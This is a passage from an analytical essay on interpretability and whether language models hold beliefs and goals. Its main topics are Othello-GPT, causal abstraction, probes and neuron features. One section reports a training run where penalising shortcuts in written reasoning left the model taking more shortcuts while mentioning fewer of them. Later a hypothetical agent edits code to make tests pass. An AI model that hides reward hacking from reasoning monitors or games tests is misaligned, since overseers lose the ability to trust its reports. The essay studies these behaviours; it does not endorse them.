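When asked how it had done the sum, Claude said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method schools teach. That method also gives 95, so no one could tell from the answer alone that the explanation was false. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned a different way of adding from training on sums. Its report fails the causal definition because the carrying it described did not produce the answer.

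Other models also add in ways that a schoolbook explanation would not describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by combining positions on the helix, somewhat like adding hours on a clock face.

People make similar mistakes. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Lederman and Mahowald see a parallel with models that detect an injection correctly and then guess "apple". People sometimes do have access to their own states, so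 false explanations don't show that a system never does. But because explanations can be false, even a plausible one needs to be checked against the mechanism, which is much easier in a network than in a person.

### Reasoning that stops mentioning shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can make this reasoning less informative. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to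 36.4 per cent.

If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would have been 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests the penalty changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts without stopping it from taking them. It doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, because gradient descent could have made those words less likely even if the model had no such aim. Either way, written reasoning is part of a model's output, and training can weaken its connection to whatever produces the answer.

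### Reliability and ownership

The injection experiments show that several post-trained models can sometimes detect a disturbance in their own activations and report it through an internal route. The evidence is strongest for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which could often name what they detected, and for large open models such as Qwen3-235B, which usually could not. Even these models missed most injections under most conditions. The models tested all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. The false explanation of addition shows that a model's success at detecting injections would be no reason to trust its account of how it reached an answer.

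*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that even perfect self-reports would not make a model's statements its own commitments. Making a commitment means taking part in a practice where others can challenge a speaker's statements and hold the speaker to them, and testing a model in isolation cannot show that it does this. This argument may be right about commitments and, like Keshet's standard for responsibility, still leave open whether a model has goals.

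Whether a system uses what it detects about itself matters more for judging whether it has goals. A model that disowns an inserted word shows an early sign of such use, because it compares the word with its own earlier state and answers accordingly. But the model did this only when asked whether it had meant the word, and the comparison served no aim beyond answering the question.

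## What findings about internal computation can prove

Both sides in this dispute cite the studies of networks' inner states. For some people, the board that Othello-GPT keeps track of proves that a network does more than follow word statistics. For others, the hundreds of local rules behind that board prove that a network contains nothing but circuitry. The first argument runs:

1. A system that only followed word statistics would have no inner states that represent what the words are about.
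2. Trained networks have such states, and changing them changes the output.
3. So trained networks do more than follow word statistics.

The opposing argument runs:

1. A circuit of simple parts explains how a network does something, such as keeping track of a board.
2. No single part of the circuit can keep track of a board.
3. So the network doesn't really keep track of a board, and all it contains is circuitry.

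### More than word statistics

"Word statistics" can mean how often words occur near one another, or it can mean any regularity in text. The first argument works if the phrase has the narrow meaning, because a table of which moves tend to follow others would have no state for each square that researchers could change to get the moves for a different position. If the phrase covers any regularity, premise 1 is false. The position on the board is a regularity behind the lists of moves, and a network could represent it while learning only from statistics.

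Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence from outside games. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 models, which were trained only on text. Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states, and found that the activations encoded the probability of each hidden state. Both results mainly show that the information is present in the activations, so they are weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT's board. Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures, including that a model that has learned that A is B may be unable to say that B is A. They still conclude that language models have robust internal representations.

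### The owl and the horse

The argument that neural networks are mere circuitry depends on the assumption that explaining how a capacity works shows it isn't real. We can check this assumption against neuroscience, which explains capacities that nobody doubts are real.

A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness by listening for it. A sound from the right reaches the owl's right ear slightly before its left. In the brainstem, nerve fibres from the two ears run along a row of cells from opposite ends, and each cell fires most strongly when signals from both ears arrive together. If a sound reaches the right ear 50 microseconds before the left, the most active cell is one that the right ear's signal takes 50 microseconds longer to reach than the left ear's. The position of the most active cell therefore indicates the sound's direction. Lloyd Jeffress proposed this kind of circuit in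 1948, and Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi later found one in the owl.

The owl can locate a mouse even though none of these cells can, and the circuit explains how. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument for mere circuitry are true of the owl, but the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

Some explanations debunk a capacity. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse stopped tapping when the questioner made a tiny involuntary movement, and that it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. This showed that the horse was responding to the questioner rather than doing arithmetic. By contrast, the explanation of the owl's hearing describes a way of finding directions, and it predicts that the owl will succeed with sounds from new places. To debunk a network's capacity, researchers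 would have to find that the network, like the horse, uses a process that gives the right answers only in special circumstances.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think researchers should choose which level of a network to study according to what they want to explain or control. They reject the idea that the lowest level is the most real, and they think no single way of dividing up a network is the correct one. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing is an activity in a brain circuit, and the opening and closing of ion channels explains the firing.

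Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, the steps it follows, and the physical form those steps take. For a neural network, the third level is matrix multiplication on computer chips. Saying "it is only circuitry" describes that level without addressing what the network computes and why, or what steps it follows.

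### Rocks and walls

If a network can be described at several levels, we need to know what makes a higher-level description true. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must match the structure of the program. Hilary Putnam gave a more formal version of the argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988). If they are right, saying that a network runs a particular algorithm means little, since a wall runs it too.

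Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B over four seconds. A rock changes slightly all the time as it warms, cools and vibrates. Call its exact physical states during those seconds 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define A as "state 1 or state 3" and B as "state 2 or state 4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B.

The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 would have shown 6 for 2 + 4. The labels on the rock cover only the four states it went through, not what it would have done if someone had kicked it.

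Chalmers developed this reply in a 1996 paper, but found that counterfactuals alone don't rule out enough. Roughly, if a system records all its inputs, a loose enough mapping can match it to any simple automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Chalmers therefore also required the separate parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and those physical parts to affect one another as the program specifies.

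### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a network implements an algorithm. It requires a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's states. Changing a state in the algorithm must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, illustrate this with a task about four items. The answer is yes if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and no otherwise. For A A B C the answer is no, because only the first pair matches.

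One algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, stores the result, and then compares it with the second pair. Another stores a copy of the first item and does everything else in one step. Both always give the right answer, so their ordinary outputs can't show which of them a network uses. Swapping stored values can. Researchers run the network on A A B C, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the stored value with those from a run on other items. The two algorithms predict different results:

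| Items that supply the stored value | Answer if the network stores whether the first pair matches | Answer if it stores the first item |
|---|---|---|
| D E F F | Yes | Yes |
| D D F G | No | Yes |

In the second row, the first algorithm receives "match", which it already had, so its answer remains no. The second algorithm receives D and now has D A B C, in which neither pair matches. Researchers repeat such swaps many times and count how often the network gives the answer that an algorithm predicts.

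To do this, they need to know which activations hold the stored value. The strictest kind of mapping gives each value its own set of neurons. A *linear* mapping also allows weighted sums of activations, such as *a*₁ + *a*₂ in the example of a probe for grammatical number. A non-linear mapping can be much more complicated. Researchers usually find the mapping by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps have the predicted effects.

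### When the mapping does the work

Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task if the mapping between them is unrestricted and the swapped values come from runs on real inputs. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart. It requires that, for each possible output, every layer has some set of activations that leads to it. The network also needs room for the algorithm's values in the right order.

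The proof works because a layer that still contains the whole input contains everything needed to calculate any value in the algorithm. A powerful mapping can calculate that value itself, then pick activations that make the network produce the required answer. The network is then credited with a calculation that the mapping performed. This is close to Chalmers's case of a system that records its inputs.

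The problem also arises in practice. On the matching task, a complex mapping made a network with random weights give the predicted answer in over 80 per cent of swaps. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the right one. With a non-linear mapping, even models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly. Two small models that never learned the task could also be matched to it.

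A random network has learned nothing about who gave whom a mango, so its perfect score can't be evidence of an algorithm. The paper's title calls this a dilemma because researchers who forbid non-linear mappings may miss information that a network stores non-linearly.

Researchers have several ways to restrict the mapping:

- *Allow only linear mappings.* The justification is the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. In a model with 410 million weights, the linear mapping's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer non-linear mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't turn it into a formal argument. Some information also seems to be stored non-linearly, and a method that assumes linearity can't test for it.
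- *Penalise complicated mappings.* A simple mapping has less capacity to solve the task itself. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy is worth how much complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.
- *Test the mapping on new kinds of input.* When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the mapping for the mango task failed. This restriction has the best justification, because an algorithm for choosing between names should work for any names. Ordinary test data are not enough, since the mappings did generalise to unseen examples that resembled the training data.

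A network with random weights is also a useful control, because if a mapping works equally well on it, the mapping's success on the trained network shows little about what training produced. The edits to Othello-GPT's board meet these standards well, because they needed only fixed directions in the activations, which are far too simple to compute the rules of Othello.

The dilemma concerns which algorithm a network runs. It casts doubt on whether a particular state, such as "these two items match", is responsible for a change in the output. It doesn't show that inner states have no effect, because changing the activations can change the output even in a random network.

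### Partial circuits

Even a good mapping usually covers only part of a network, and circuit tracing gave a satisfying account of Claude on only a minority of prompts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks' mechanisms. The reasons it gives are mostly practical, including the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. It is also unclear what a complete list of circuits would contain. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what counts as a circuit.

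This gap matters more for the view that there is only circuitry. Researchers can use one circuit to show that a state representing Texas helps produce an answer, even if they don't understand the rest of the model. But to show that a model contains no plan or goal, they would have to look everywhere one could be.

### Probes for belief

Several groups have tried to find out what a language model believes by training probes to separate true sentences from false ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two such methods and found that the probes often failed on sentences containing "not".

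A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation, *a*₁, tracks whether a sentence is true, and another, *a*₂, tracks whether the city and the country in it belong together:

| Sentence | *a*₁ | *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | 1 | −1 |

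The two activations are identical for the first two sentences. A probe trained only on sentences like these may rely on *a*₂, and will be wrong about every negated sentence if it does. This failure shows that the probe was not detecting truth, but the model may still track truth somewhere else. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later reported a pattern much like the table's in several models, and trained more reliable probes by including negated sentences.

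Even a better probe would not be enough to show that a model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the model might also have to use its marking of sentences as true or false when it determines what to write. They consider the evidence on whether models do this unsettled.

### Labels and single neurons

Researchers also have to decide what a state represents, and they can infer too much. Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" sometimes means a pattern inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. Calling a pattern "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" can suggest that researchers know what it stands for, when they may know only which texts activate it.

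Until recently, many researchers thought that single neurons were a poor place to look for meaning. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store several concepts in each neuron, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate them.

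In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Jobs that seem unrelated often have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job.

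Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

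In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reported similar results from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John the Evangelist, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automatic description of what activated the neuron had missed this connection. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They read these contributions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found could give noisy readings.

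A large model can be complex even if its neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

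If Cammarata and the Anthropic researchers are right, the main benefit of using neurons is that researchers have less freedom to choose a mapping. The network's own structure determines what its neurons are, whereas a researcher has to train a non-linear mapping or a sparse autoencoder. It would then be harder to credit a network with an algorithm that the mapping supplied. Neurons also seem useful for intervention, since Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that they could be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

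People would still choose the labels, and neither of the two opposing arguments would be stronger. A network made of readable parts can still track the state of a game board, just as an owl with a well-understood brainstem can still find a mouse. A neuron for "John" is no evidence that the network wants anything.

### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that knowing which concepts are active in a model is not enough to know what it is representing. If researchers find that "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even when researchers know the whole proposition, they also need to know the model's attitude to it. A model may represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened, because it is supposing so for the sake of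 argument, or because it aims to cause one.

Chalmers proposes a long-term project called "thought logging", which would record a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. The philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Researchers already have the equivalent of all the physical facts about a network, and the problem is still hard.

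One way to tell a belief from a goal is by its effects. Suppose an agent system has a state that represents "all the tests pass". If the state is a belief, a failed test should change it, and the system should stop looking for faults while it lasts. If it is a goal, it should persist after a failed test and lead the system to edit the code. Researchers could check this by switching the state on before and after a test fails. A single word-like feature, such as the one for "rabbit" in Claude's couplet, provides much less evidence for telling the two apart.

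Chalmers uses "attitude" so broadly that a thermostat plausibly has attitudes, such as representing the temperature as 60 degrees and having the goal of reaching 70. This lets researchers study models without first deciding whether they have minds. But a thermostat's goal comes from its owner, so finding a goal in this sense in a model wouldn't show whose goal it is.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident about representations than about goals. They accept that coding agents divide tasks into steps, test their work and change plans that fail, all of which looks like acting on beliefs and desires. But users set the goals, many agents start each session without memories, and a small change in wording can greatly change what a model does. A model might have different goals in each session, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains its varied behaviour. Researchers could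 help decide between these possibilities by looking for an inner state that steers the model in the same direction when it writes poetry, plays chess and repairs code.

### Cause, source and ownership

Interpretability can settle whether a network is active in the causal sense. The evidence is good when a state is active in ordinary runs, a simple mapping identifies it, changing it has the predicted effect on new kinds of input, and the same method fails on a random network. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board meets most of these standards. A sceptic could still appeal to the causal exclusion argument, but would then have to deny that people's beliefs cause anything either.

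The source sense depends partly on facts outside the network. Suppose a model processes the same text twice, first because a user typed it, and later because an agent system's timer started a new cycle using notes the system had written. Every activation could be identical, even though the system started the process and wrote the text only in the second case. Researchers could measure how strongly the model's earlier states affect its later ones, but they could not tell from the activations where the system ends or who wrote the text.

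Activations alone can show even less about whether a network's goals are its own. The lucky network, whose random weights happen to match those of a trained one, has all the same inner states. If goals depend on a history of learning, the two networks differ in a way that their activations cannot reveal. If goals depend on self-maintenance, researchers need to know what keeps the system running and what would happen if it stopped working. Inner evidence matters most on accounts like Butlin's, where it also matters whether a system reasons with its goals and whether those goals fit together. If researchers found one state that steered o3 towards a high score in coding, conversation and planning, they would have evidence of a stable aim. Butlin could count that as evidence of a desire, but Jaeger would still ask what the model stood to lose.
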